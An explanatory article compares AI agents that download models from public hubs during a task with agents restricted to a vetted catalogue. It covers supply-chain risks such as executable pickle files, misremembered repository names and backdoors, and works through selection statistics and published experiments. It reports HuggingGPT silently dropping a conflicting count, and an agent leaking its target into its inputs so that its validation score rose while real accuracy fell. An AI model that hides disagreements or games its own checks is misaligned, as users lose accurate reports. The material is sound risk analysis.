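# AI agents that fetch models at run time, compared with agents limited to a fixed catalogue

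## How an agent obtains and runs an outside model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls tools to carry it out, reads the results and decides on the next step. Some of those tools are themselves trained models. A fetching agent searches an outside repository for a model during the task, then downloads and runs it. An agent with a fixed catalogue, also known as a local model zoo, may use only models that somebody installed in advance. Either agent can choose the wrong model, fail to make it work, use a poor one because no suitable one exists, or run harmful code. However, these failures can arise at different steps of the work, and some steps exist only for the fetching agent.

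### Weights, hubs, cards and loaders

A trained model consists of a program, which sets the order of the calculations, and weights, the learned numbers that determine what the calculations produce. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. The same program can outline tumours with one checkpoint and roads with another. Opening the checkpoint files shows only millions of numbers, so users depend heavily on the publisher's description of a model.

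A specialist model is one trained for a single domain or task. General language models are now strong enough that an agent's need for one is open to question. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons to use specialist models: language models handled only text, complicated requests needed several models working together, and general models did worse on some hard tasks than models given extra training for them. The first reason has largely lapsed, since many general models now accept images. The third still applies when the data are unusual. For example, a satellite may record a dozen bands of light, most of them invisible to the eye, and a model trained on ordinary photographs has no input for the invisible ones. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, goes further, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. He holds that specialist models often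 outperform a single all-purpose one, though he is not a neutral judge because his company hosts such models.

A model hub is a public site where anyone can publish models for others to download. Hugging Face runs the largest. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. The firm also reports that about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Most models an agent could fetch have therefore had few users who might have noticed a fault.

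Each model is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a version history. Alongside the weights, the publisher may include a model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, data, results and limits. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists tasks, languages and evaluation results among the details a publisher can add, but the publisher may leave them out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the hub's download history, found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

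The loader is the software that turns downloaded files into a running model. It typically reads a configuration file, builds the program that the file describes and copies the weights into place. This is often harmless, but it can run code from the download in two ways. Pickle, a Python file format long used for weights, can run code when the loader opens the file. Some repositories also contain remote code, program files that the loader runs if the user or the agent allows it. Publishers usually include these files because the loader does not support the model's design.

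### One lake, two agents

Suppose a user gives an agent two satellite images of the same lake, taken ten years apart, and asks how much surface the lake has lost. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, so the agent can calculate the loss once it has labelled every pixel as water or land. If the first image has, say, 520,000 water pixels and the second 430,000, the lake has shrunk from 52 square kilometres to 43, a loss of 9. Labelling the pixels with an outside model takes up to eight stages: notice that a capability is missing, search for a model, select one, download it, load it, fit it to the data, run it and check the result.

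A fetching agent first checks its own list of tools. Suppose it has to measure the area of a lake in an image, and it has tools that remove clouds and draw boxes around objects but none that outlines water. It may overlook the missing tool and report the area of a box drawn around the lake. It may also wrongly conclude that it needs a trained model. Water reflects green light and absorbs near-infrared, so the formula (green − infrared) / (green + infrared) gives mostly positive values over open water. In many clear images, this formula is enough to outline the lake.

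If the agent does search, it sends the hub a phrase such as "water segmentation satellite", and it misses a suitable model if the publisher described it in other words. The agent may also have to choose among many near-copies of the same model. Of the 30 trending entries on the first page of Hugging Face's list in October 2026, four were versions of one DeepSeek model. Three of the four came from other publishers, and two of those had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, which means that someone has tried to remove the model's trained refusals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a layer of such intermediaries, who compress, retrain or repackage other publishers' models.

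Suppose the search returns three candidates. One was trained on aerial photographs with 30-centimetre pixels, one on radar data, and one on images from the right satellite, but only of European rivers. All three model cards list high accuracy, each measured on the publisher's own test data. The agent can easily choose the wrong model at this point, and the cards don't show how well the third would work on a salty lake in a desert.

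To download the model it has chosen, the agent requests a repository from the hub by publisher and name. A language model can misremember or invent that name, and if a stranger has registered it, the agent may download the stranger's files. Even in the right repository, the files may have changed since the publisher wrote the model card. The agent or its operator can guard against such changes by pinning one exact version by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if the contents change. Pinning does not protect against a wrong name, because the agent can also pin a version in the wrong repository.

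Loading can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing library or weights that do not match the program, and these failures produce an error message. A pickle file or remote code can also contain harmful code, which may produce no error message and runs before the agent has seen any results.

Fitting means adapting the downloaded model to the task. The agent can fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further on new examples, or leave the weights unchanged and train a small predictor on the model's outputs. Both methods need labelled data. If the user has marked water by hand in 40 small patches, the agent may fit the model so closely to those patches that it does worse on the rest of the lake.

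Mistakes in running the model are harder to notice. If the agent passes the colour bands in the wrong order, or gives values from 0 to 10,000 to a model that expects 0 to 1, the model will still return a map of water and land.

The last stage matters because it can catch the mistakes described in the previous paragraph. An execution check would miss them, since it establishes only that the model loads and returns output. An acceptance test measures accuracy on labelled data from the task against a stated threshold, say 95% of pixels correct on 20 patches that the agent kept out of the fitting. A model with a decent score can still give a misleading answer here, because the question is about a difference between two images. If the model misses 5% of the water in the first image and none in the second, the measured area falls from 49.4 to 43 square kilometres, so the reported loss is 6.4 instead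 of 9, an error of 29%. An acceptance test can also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs, unless the test data include such inputs. If no candidate passes, the agent should abstain, which means either declining to use any of the models and saying so, or answering by another method that it names, such as the two-band formula.

Another agent has the same images and a fixed catalogue of forty models, which a colleague of the user installed and tested last year. It can overlook the gap in its tools just as the fetching agent can, but to search for a model it only has to read a short list. If the list includes a tested water model, selection is nearly trivial, and the agent downloads nothing, so it cannot request the wrong repository or pick up a changed file. The colleague has already dealt with the missing libraries. The model could still contain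 harmful code that the colleague missed, and that code would then be present in every task that uses the model.

A fixed catalogue does little to prevent errors in the later stages. The agent can still overfit, swap the bands or mistake an execution check for an acceptance test. The colleague tested the model on the lakes they had in mind, which may not resemble this one. If the catalogue has no water model, the agent cannot fetch one. It can abstain or use the closest model available, perhaps a farmland model with a class for irrigation ponds. An agent that fetches models faces the same choice when the hub has nothing suitable, but presumably less often.

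### HuggingGPT

The best-known early attempt to put a language model in charge of such a sequence was HuggingGPT, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia presented in 2023. Shen and colleagues connected ChatGPT to more than 400 specialist models for 24 kinds of task. Their central idea was to use language as the interface. Each model on the hub has a written description, so a language model can choose among models by reading their descriptions, and adding a new model only requires adding its description to the prompt.

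HuggingGPT works in four stages. In task planning, ChatGPT splits the request into tasks and records each task's identifier, type, inputs and dependencies on other tasks. In an example from the project's README, copied on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, a user asks for a new image with the pose of one picture and the content of another. The plan has three tasks: extract the pose, caption the second picture, and then generate an image from both results. In model selection, the program filters the models by type and shortlists them by popularity, and ChatGPT picks one. In task execution, the chosen models run, in parallel where no task depends on another. In response generation, ChatGPT turns the logged results into an answer.

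This design has no fitting step or acceptance test, and a sample session in HuggingGPT's README shows how that can matter. A user asks how many zebras appear in three photographs. For one photograph, both models run without error, but the captioning model returns "two zebras" and the object detector finds three. HuggingGPT's final answer, four zebras in all, uses the detector's count and does not mention the disagreement.

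HuggingGPT was hardly a fetching agent by present standards, since its README documents no mode in which the program downloads new weights in the middle of a task. A setting with three values determines where models run. With `local`, the program uses only models on the operator's machine. With `huggingface`, it sends the data to Hugging Face's servers, which run the model and return the output. With `hybrid`, it uses both, and Shen and colleagues gave local copies priority because they were faster, although they covered fewer models. Under `local` and `hybrid`, the operator has to run a download script before starting the server, and a second setting determines how many of the local models to load (`minimal`, `standard` or `full`). The default configuration needed more than 284 gigabytes of disk space, 126 of them for a single family of image models. Using the remote servers required no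 disk space for models, but the servers were unstable, and the README warns that this could limit which models were available.

### Agents that search for themselves

Current coding agents can write and run their own programs, so fetching a model may take one line of code. Hugging Face counts "tens of millions of requests" to its hub from such agents. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code made 23.9% of the month's agent requests and OpenAI's Codex 19.8%, while 37.7% came from agents without a registered name. These numbers are limited evidence of how often agents fetch models, because they mix searches for models with dataset uploads and training jobs, cover only traffic through the company's Python library, and are published as monthly shares without totals. Agents clearly use the hub at scale, but the data don't measure how often an agent runs a model that no person chose.

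Research systems search for models in different places. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for machine-learning competitions that searches the open web through Google. *RemoteEvolver* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for satellite images that searches GitHub and Hugging Face when its tools can't do the task, then downloads the weights itself.

### Between open and closed

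Most real systems fall between the two extremes. They differ in who decides which models are available and whether anyone examines a model before the agent runs it.

HuggingGPT's remote mode is one intermediate case. The agent can use many models without downloading their files to the user's machine, so any harmful code in those files would run on someone else's servers. However, the user's data must be sent to those servers.

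In a more sensible compromise, people pick a few dozen or a few hundred public models from a hub, test them and install them. For the agent, this is a fixed catalogue like any other. Its quality depends on how well people chose the models, and it becomes outdated as better ones appear on the hub.

An organisation can also keep a pinned mirror, a private copy of chosen repositories with each one fixed to an exact version. The agent may still search the mirror and download from it during a task, as a fetching agent would, but nobody outside the organisation can alter what it receives. Hugging Face makes this feasible by storing models in repositories built on Git, a system that records every change and gives each saved version its own hash. The company also offers "storage buckets" for files such as training checkpoints, but these keep no version history, so an operator who wants to pin a file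 from a bucket must record its hash separately. Pinning does not check whether a file is safe, so a file that was harmful when copied remains harmful.

Some catalogues grow during use. The satellite agent of Xu and colleagues keeps every fetched tool that passes an execution check and offers it again in later tasks. The first use of a tool has all the risks of open fetching. Later uses resemble those of a fixed catalogue, except that no person has vetted the tool, and a badly chosen model that runs without errors can keep giving poor answers for a long time.

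### Models, text, packages and skills

Agents fetch many things besides models, and the risks differ. The web search in Nam and colleagues' system returns text that serves as advice, namely descriptions of models and example code. The agent then writes its own script, trains each candidate and scores it on held-out data. If the script downloads a ready-made checkpoint, the agent has also fetched a model, and the stages from download onwards apply.

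Software packages are libraries of ordinary program code, which agents routinely install. They can be malicious too, but a reviewer can read the source and test what each function does, whereas no one can read a set of weights that way. Agent skills, in the system of Xu and colleagues, are written instructions that the agent derives from successful runs and stores separately from its tools. A skill may include the step of cutting an image into tiles before looking for water, but it cannot detect the water itself.

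A model download often includes text and code as well as weights. A water model, for example, may come with a model card to read, a package to install and remote code to run, and any of these may cause the task to fail. An experiment that compares an agent with hub access to one without it can therefore measure the value of the extra text and code along with that of the weights.

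## What calculation says about choosing from a large catalogue

Hugging Face lists more than three million models, while a fixed catalogue might hold twenty. Some effects of that difference follow from basic probability. The calculations below use invented round numbers for accuracies, harm rates and costs, so the direction of each result matters more than its size.

### The winner's score is partly luck

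Suppose an agent picks the model whose model card reports the highest accuracy. Each accuracy figure reflects the model's quality and some luck, such as an easy test set. The top model has usually had more luck than most, so its figure tends to be too high even if the figures are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their example, someone chooses among three options using noisy estimates. If the options are equally good, the one that looks best falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. If their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54. The original paper mistakenly gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The effect therefore shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the options become easier to tell apart.

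Suppose the models' true accuracy follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.05. Suppose also that each visible score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.05, about what a test on 84 labelled examples would give. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. By the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the best of 10 normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. The top score therefore averages 0.70 + 1.54 × 0.071 = 0.81 among 10 candidates and 0.93 among 1,000. Real differences between models account for half of the variance in scores, so on average only half of the top-scoring model's lead over the mean is real. Its true accuracy averages 0.75 with 10 candidates and 0.81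 with 1,000.

| Candidates | Winner's visible score | Winner's true accuracy | True accuracy if one publisher in 1,000 invents a top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

When scores are reported honestly, a larger catalogue still gets the agent a model that is 6 points better, although the overstatement in the model's score grows from about 5 points to 11.

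A small catalogue may have the advantage of being well tested. An agent that knows the exact accuracy of ten models from the same population gets an average of 0.78 by picking the best, still below the 0.81 it gets by using noisy scores to choose among a hub's thousand models. The hub loses this lead if the noise in its scores exceeds about 0.093, roughly the noise of a test on 24 examples. It also loses the lead if the catalogue's builders chose models that average 0.74 instead of 0.70, which seems achievable.

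The formula has held up fairly well on real selection problems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions. They picked the best of four rewrites by its score on a small test, then scored the winner on fresh questions. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The normal-distribution formula's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average, and was too high where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

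Public leaderboards show smaller effects because they use more questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 language-model leaderboards were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The largest overstatement was on a test of 50 tasks. Halving it would take about four times as many tasks, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of tasks. The estimates cover only the luck of which tasks were on the test, not publishers' selective reporting of their best results.

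The scores of models on a real hub do not follow a bell curve. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 models from four families on Hugging Face and found that the vast majority were over 10 points worse than the best in their family. In the Llama family, a random model answered 60.1% of questions correctly, the popular official version 71.3% and the best model 74.7%. Giving every model ten questions and taking the top scorer produced 66.5% on average, which was better than a random model but worse than the official version. Even with fifty questions each, this method did worse than the official version in three of the four families. It did much better in the fourth, the Mistral family, whose official version was weak. The large catalogue did contain better models, but a short test often failed to find them.

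### When scores are not honest

The calculation also assumes that every score has the same kind of error. If one of the thousand publishers instead makes up a score of 0.99, the agent picks that publisher's model. Its true accuracy averages 0.70, the same as for a model picked at random.

The last column of the table shows the results if each publisher does this with probability 0.001. A list of 10 candidates includes at least one such publisher 1% of the time, and a list of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. The agent now does slightly worse with 1,000 candidates than with 10. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that when differently biased bidders compete in an auction, the winner is selected partly for its bias.

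This can happen without anyone lying, because a few very large honest errors are enough, for example from publishers who accidentally tested on their training data. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares kinds of error in a measure used for selection. With normally distributed errors, a higher score remains a sign of higher quality, though an increasingly weak one. With errors from a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common, higher scores can indicate lower quality among the top scorers. The mathematics in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) leads to a similar conclusion, that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting hard on the measure can be no better than not selecting. Accuracy can't exceed 1, which limits the size of an error, but in most searches an error of 0.3 would be enough to lift a model above all those without large errors.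 The problem would be worse if the worst models had the largest errors, a case that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also analyses. That seems plausible on a hub, since publishers of poor models have the most reason to exaggerate.

If the thousand candidates are near-copies of only ten models, each repackaged a hundred times by other people, the winner's true accuracy cannot average more than 0.78. Its visible score can still rise if each copy has its own test result.

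An agent can avoid invented scores by testing the candidates itself on the user's data. It can use its questions more efficiently if it doesn't give every model the same number. Kahana and colleagues dropped all but 100 models after a short first round and gave the remaining models more questions. With an average of ten questions per model, their method beat the popular official version in all four families. However, an agent has to download and load each model to test it, so testing 500 candidates creates 500 chances to load a harmful one.

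### How often an agent meets a harmful model

Suppose each model is harmful with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and a harmful model does damage every time an agent runs it. If a fetching agent uses a different model for each of 1,000 tasks, the probability that it runs at least one harmful model is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The probability that a catalogue of 20 models contains a harmful one is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%.

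This comparison makes the catalogue look safer than it is, because an agent uses each entry many times. Suppose the agent with the catalogue also completes 1,000 tasks, using each of its 20 models 50 times, and each model has a 0.001 chance of being harmful. The expected number of harmful runs is 20 × 0.001 × 50 = 1, the same as for the fetching agent (1,000 × 0.001 = 1). The fetching agent will most likely have zero, one or two harmful runs, while the agent with the catalogue will almost always have none and occasionally have fifty.

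Which agent is safer depends on the kind of harm. If a single harmful run is enough to steal the user's passwords and later runs add little, the catalogue is much safer, with a 2% chance of harm against 63%. If a model quietly gives wrong answers and each one does further damage, the two do equal damage on average. But if somebody notices the first harmful run, the catalogue is safer in this case too, because removing one entry prevents the other 49 harmful runs. Removing a model helps the fetching agent less, since it would have moved on to a different one anyway.

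If nobody notices the harm, a catalogue reduces the expected number of harmful runs only if checking lowers the probability that a model is harmful. A check that catches nine in ten harmful models would cut the expected number from 1 to 0.1 under either arrangement, but the catalogue would need only 20 checks, because each check covers every run that uses that model, while the fetching agent would need 1,000. With 100 hours available, a security team could spend five hours on each catalogue model or six minutes on each fetched model.

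The assumption that fetches are independent is doubtful, since nearly all downloads go to a small share of models. An agent that keeps fetching the same 20 popular models has roughly the same exposure as one limited to a 20-model catalogue, if it pins their versions. Its operator could also check those 20 models. Popularity doesn't prove that a model is safe, though, since attackers can inflate download counts.

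Harmful models are also probably more common among the models an agent picks than among all models, because attackers want theirs to be picked. If the publishers who invent a top score in the earlier calculation are also the ones who upload harmful files, an agent that searches 1,000 candidates and trusts their scores would run a harmful model in 63% of its tasks, not 0.1%. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the exposure calculation depends on how the agent chooses. The people who assemble a catalogue could also be fooled by an invented score, but they make only twenty choices.

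### When to use no model at all

Sometimes the best available model is still not worth using. Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and declining to answer is worth zero. If the answer is right with probability p, using the model is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the agent should use the model only if p is above 0.8.

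This is a version of Chow's reject rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The usual form assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to an error and c to declining, which gives a threshold of 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. The threshold here is the same because declining gives up 1 of the 5 points that separate a right answer from a wrong one.

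The threshold rises if the agent has another method. In the lake example, suppose the two-band formula is worth 0.5 on average. The model's average value must then exceed 0.5 instead of zero, so p must exceed (0.5 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.9.

The optimizer's curse can lead an agent to use a model whose true accuracy is below the threshold. Suppose a model's accuracy is the probability that its answer is right. The typical winner among 10 candidates has a visible score of 0.81, just enough to pass, so the agent expects to gain 0.04 per answer. The model's true accuracy is 0.75, so the agent loses 0.23 per answer. An agent that knew how noisy the scores were would discount the score by half its lead over the mean, and would require a visible score of at least 0.90 before using any model. A fresh acceptance test is a simpler remedy, but it has to be large. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 questions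 kept out of the selection removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is too much to tell 0.75 from 0.81 reliably.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the agent knows p exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. When the probabilities are estimated, a single threshold is no longer the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. For the lake, the agent could require more certainty to label a pixel as water than to label it as land.

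The confidence stated by an agent's own language model is a poor substitute. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but often high for both. For one DeepSeek setting the two averages were nearly identical, so no threshold on stated confidence would have helped much.

Agents may also have learned the wrong penalty for mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer scores no worse than declining, so L is zero, the threshold is zero, and guessing is always at least as good as declining. The paper proposes stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, which for t = 0.8 is the loss of 4 used above. Only tests can show whether agents decline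 when no model is suitable.

### Inputs that have to come from elsewhere

The results depend heavily on numbers that cannot be calculated. If one model in 100,000 is harmful instead of one in 1,000, the chance of meeting one in 1,000 fetches drops from 63% to 1%. The noise in a model card's score is just as uncertain, because much of it may come from differences between the publisher's data and the user's, which a larger test set from the publisher would not reduce. The calculations also assume that the agent compares all the candidates and takes the one with the best score. A real agent might take the first search result, or a model whose name it remembers from training, and then both the benefit of a large catalogue and the size of the curse would differ from the values calculated here.

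## Experiments comparing fetched models with a fixed catalogue

It takes an experiment to measure how much a gap in a catalogue worsens an agent's results, and how often the agent finds a model that fills it. The same agent must attempt the same tasks with a fixed catalogue and with the ability to fetch models. Xu and colleagues came close to this with RemoteEvolver, their agent for satellite images. They gave it a complete fixed set of tools, a reduced set, or the reduced set plus whatever it could fetch from GitHub and Hugging Face. Some of the tools contain trained models and others are ordinary programs.

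### Fetching recovered most of the lost accuracy

RemoteEvolver can also write its own skills, so the comparison that best isolates the effect of fetching models is the one with that feature turned off. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 70 tasks from the Earth-Bench benchmark and 94 from OpenEarthAgent-Bench, so they can be converted into numbers of tasks solved.

| Toolset, without skill learning | Earth-Bench | OpenEarthAgent-Bench |
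|---|---|---|
| Complete and fixed | 35 of 70 (50.00%) | 26 of 94 (27.66%) |
| Reduced and fixed | 13 of 70 (18.57%) | 11 of 94 (11.70%) |
| Reduced, plus fetched tools | 32 of 70 (45.71%) | 25 of 94 (26.60%) |

With the reduced toolset, the agent solved 22 fewer tasks on Earth-Bench and 15 fewer on OpenEarthAgent-Bench than with the complete toolset. Fetching raised the totals by 19 and 14, leaving them three tasks (4.3 percentage points) and one task (1.1 points) below the complete toolset. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% margins of error on these differences are about ±17 and ±13 points. The true margins are probably narrower because every arrangement was tested on the same tasks, but the experiment is still too small to show whether fetching or the complete toolset is more accurate. It does show that fetching was much better than using the reduced toolset alone.

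With skill learning, the agent solved 39 and 36 tasks using the complete toolset and 33 and 29 using fetched tools, so the complete toolset's lead grew to six and seven tasks. Xu and colleagues' main result is an average gain of 23.86 points when tools are missing. That gain includes the effect of skill learning and is measured against the reduced toolset, so it shows how well the agent recovers from missing tools but provides little evidence about how fetching compares with a good catalogue.

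### How the agent built its collection

Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks 7 to 3. The agent worked through the larger part in eight stages, collecting tools as it went, and they tested it on the smaller part. During a task, it searched for a tool when it lacked an operation or when an intermediate result looked unsatisfactory. It checked README files and model documentation for the operation, data type and output format the task needed. It then downloaded the code and any weights, set up the software environment and wrote an interface for calling the tool.

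Each tool had to pass an execution check, but there was no acceptance test. If a tool failed the check, the agent used the error message to correct the interface and tried again.

Xu and colleagues froze the toolset for the test, so both arrangements were fixed catalogues by then. People had assembled one, and an agent had added to the other. The scores measure how good the agent's collection was, but not problems that could arise when an agent fetches a model during a test task, such as a slow download.

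The complete toolset also had an advantage that real catalogues lack, because it was designed to cover every task. Anyone who installs models in advance has to guess which tasks will come up. The reduced set contained only basic tools. Most real catalogues presumably fall between the two, and if so, fetching would add less than it did here.

Xu and colleagues turned fetching off whenever the toolset was complete, so their results don't show whether a well-equipped agent gains or loses by fetching more. Many operators will need to know this, because they already have a decent catalogue and must decide whether to let the agent look beyond it.

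### What the agent lost, and what it never found

The agent sometimes failed tasks that it had solved on the previous attempt. Xu and colleagues call the share of previously solved tasks that it failed the "retention rate", a confusing name because a higher rate means the agent retained less. With fetching alone, the rate was 16.67% on Earth-Bench and 45.95% on OpenEarthAgent-Bench.

The second figure fits 17 losses out of 37 tasks. If Xu and colleagues applied their definition as written, the agent had solved 37 tasks on its previous attempt and only 25 at the end. That earlier total would be well above the 26 it solved with the complete toolset, so when an operator stops the agent from collecting tools could matter more than the choice between the two arrangements. Xu and colleagues do report that accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated from stage to stage.

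Skill learning without fetching also caused losses. With the reduced toolset, its loss rate was 46.67% on OpenEarthAgent-Bench, almost the same as for fetching alone, and zero on Earth-Bench. With the complete toolset, the rates were 13.33% and 23.08% respectively. Some of the losses may also be ordinary variation between runs, which repeated tests of an unchanged agent would reveal.

Xu and colleagues argue that new tools make planning noisier because the agent calls irrelevant ones on tasks that were simple before, then runs out of steps or accumulates small errors. Xu and colleagues also blame skills that look relevant but conflict with the task, and a planner that overlooks constraints written in the skills. A large fixed catalogue could cause the same needless calls, so this problem comes partly from having many tools, however the agent got them.

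Fetching also helped mainly on familiar work. Xu and colleagues separated test tasks that resembled the earlier ones from tasks that did not. The percentages imply only 14 unlike tasks on Earth-Bench and 11 on OpenEarthAgent-Bench, and fetching alone gained one unlike task on each benchmark. This suggests weak transfer, but the evidence is weak because there were so few tasks. The OpenEarthAgent-Bench figures are also inconsistent. Fetching alone gained 10.84 points on similar tasks and 9.09 on unlike ones, but the reported overall gain is 14.90. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong or use a different baseline.

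On Earth-Bench, the agent started with 63 of 86 tools. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recovered 13 of the 23 missing tools, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 12, and MiniMax M3 recovered only one. Access to the hub therefore does little for a fetching agent if its language model is bad at finding and installing tools.

GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless solved the most tasks, 41 of 70, up from 11 before it fetched tools and learned skills. It had also found eight tools that were not in the original complete set, so it may have replaced some of the missing tools with alternatives. The comparison of language models started only from the reduced toolset, so it can't show whether Luna would have done better with the complete one.

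One of Xu and colleagues' examples closely resembles the lake task described earlier. Asked about the effects of a drought, the agent first tried to outline a lake with a brightness threshold and got the boundary wrong. With fetching switched on, it found a model called RemoteSAM, outlined the water and completed the task. RemoteSAM's developers include several members of the RemoteEvolver team, so the researchers knew that a suitable public model existed, which an ordinary user often won't know.

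The full system, with fetching and skills, also used more tokens (the units of text that language models process) than agents with fixed tools. It used additional tokens while building its collection. However, nobody measured the human work of assembling the complete toolset for the fixed-tool agents, which might outweigh the extra token use.

### Searching the web for advice about models

Most other comparisons involve agents that search for information about models and then write their own training code. MLE-STAR, the machine-learning agent of Nam and colleagues, looks up four recent models for each task and scores a simple program built around each one. It merges the best programs until a merge lowers the score, then repeatedly improves whichever part of the resulting program affects the score most.

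Nam and colleagues tested MLE-STAR on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The competitions come from MLE-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent's entry on held-out data and determines whether it would have won a medal against the human entrants. In the headline result, MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of runs, compared with 25.8% for an earlier agent called AIDE, but the two agents used different language models. When both used Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of runs, or in 37.9% without its final step of combining complete solutions.

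We don't know how much of that comes from the search, because Nam and colleagues never ran MLE-STAR with the search turned off. In the fairest available comparison, MLE-STAR won medals in 25 of 66 runs (37.9%) and AIDE in 17 of 66 (25.8%). Part of this difference is unrelated to choosing models, since MLE-STAR produced a valid entry in 63 runs and AIDE in 52. Among valid entries, the medal rates were about 40% and 33%. The remaining gap could come from the search, from the targeted improvements, or from two extra checks that look for unused data and for test data leaking into training.

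There is some direct evidence that the search changed which models the agent used. For image classification, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a design from 2015, while MLE-STAR tended to choose newer ones such as EfficientNet and ViT. Current language models can probably suggest these designs without searching, so the benefit may be smaller today. The search also missed useful models. MLE-STAR successfully used one of these, RealMLP, only after a person added its description by hand.

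A smaller test comes closer to comparing web search with a fixed catalogue. Nam and colleagues compared MLE-STAR with AutoGluon, a program that searches a predefined set of models, on four competitions with tabular data. MLE-STAR won three, two by a wide margin and one by half a percentage point of accuracy. AutoGluon won the fourth, which involved predicting the cost of media campaigns, with an error of 0.2707 against 0.2911. MLE-STAR also beat DS-Agent, which relies on a hand-collected set of past solutions, on all four tasks when both used the same language model. These results favour web search, but there were only four tasks, and the programs differ in much more than web access.

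Testing each candidate on held-out data should protect MLE-STAR from most of the optimizer's curse that comes with trusting publishers' scores, but only if the test is sound. In one competition, with the leakage check switched off, the agent built an input from the answer it was supposed to predict. Its validation accuracy rose from 0.8188 to 0.8677, while its accuracy on the real test fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343. An agent with a fixed catalogue could make the same mistake. Searching also adds work for MLE-STAR's users, who are responsible, according to The Decoder, for checking the licences of the models and web content it finds.

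### When the search finds the answers

The benchmark creates a more serious problem for these results, because an agent with web search can retrieve the winners' own explanations of the competition it is taking (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*). Kaggle competitors often publish their winning solutions, and MLE-STAR's search instruction is to find models and code "to win the above competition". The MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions partly because of fairness concerns of this kind.

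Nam and colleagues checked for copying by asking a language model to compare MLE-STAR's final programs with 25 popular discussions from seven of the competitions. It rated all the programs sufficiently novel. The check covered fewer than a third of the competitions. It also wouldn't catch an agent that wrote its own code but learned from the winners which model to use, and that is the most useful thing a search for models could reveal.

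Jin and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid the problem. They held out 12 competitions as tests and had an agent write advice from 148 others, excluding any that the test competitions could have influenced. Excluding a competition by name would not have been enough, because a later edition of the same contest may reuse its winning code. With the advice, a machine-learning agent's average normalised score rose by 123.9%. When the agent could consult the advice as needed, it improved on all 12 competitions, with statistically significant gains on 11.

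This is good evidence that outside knowledge helps when leaks are controlled. However, the agent read notes from a library completed before the test began and did not search during the task, so the result supports a well-prepared fixed collection at least as much as live search. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of downloaded weights. In one example, the agent without the notes still wrote a program that loads a public text model by name, downloading it if it is not already on the machine.

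*KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) describes another agent that searches for advice, using research papers and winning Kaggle solutions to similar tasks. The complete system beat earlier agents, including AIDE, by an average of 3% on MLE-bench. It is unclear how much the advice contributed, because the agent also combines its strongest programs and drops weak ones early. The agent's lead may be smaller on a new problem, since a winning solution to a similar task can reveal much of the answer.

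### More tools mean more wrong choices

Extra tools can lower an agent's performance even when they aren't fetched. Xu and colleagues ran five other satellite-image agents with both the complete and the reduced toolset, and accuracy was 14.32 points lower on average with the reduced one. But one of the five, RemoteAgent, solved 17 tasks on OpenEarthAgent-Bench with the reduced set and only 10 with the complete one. On Earth-Bench, it solved three tasks with either set.

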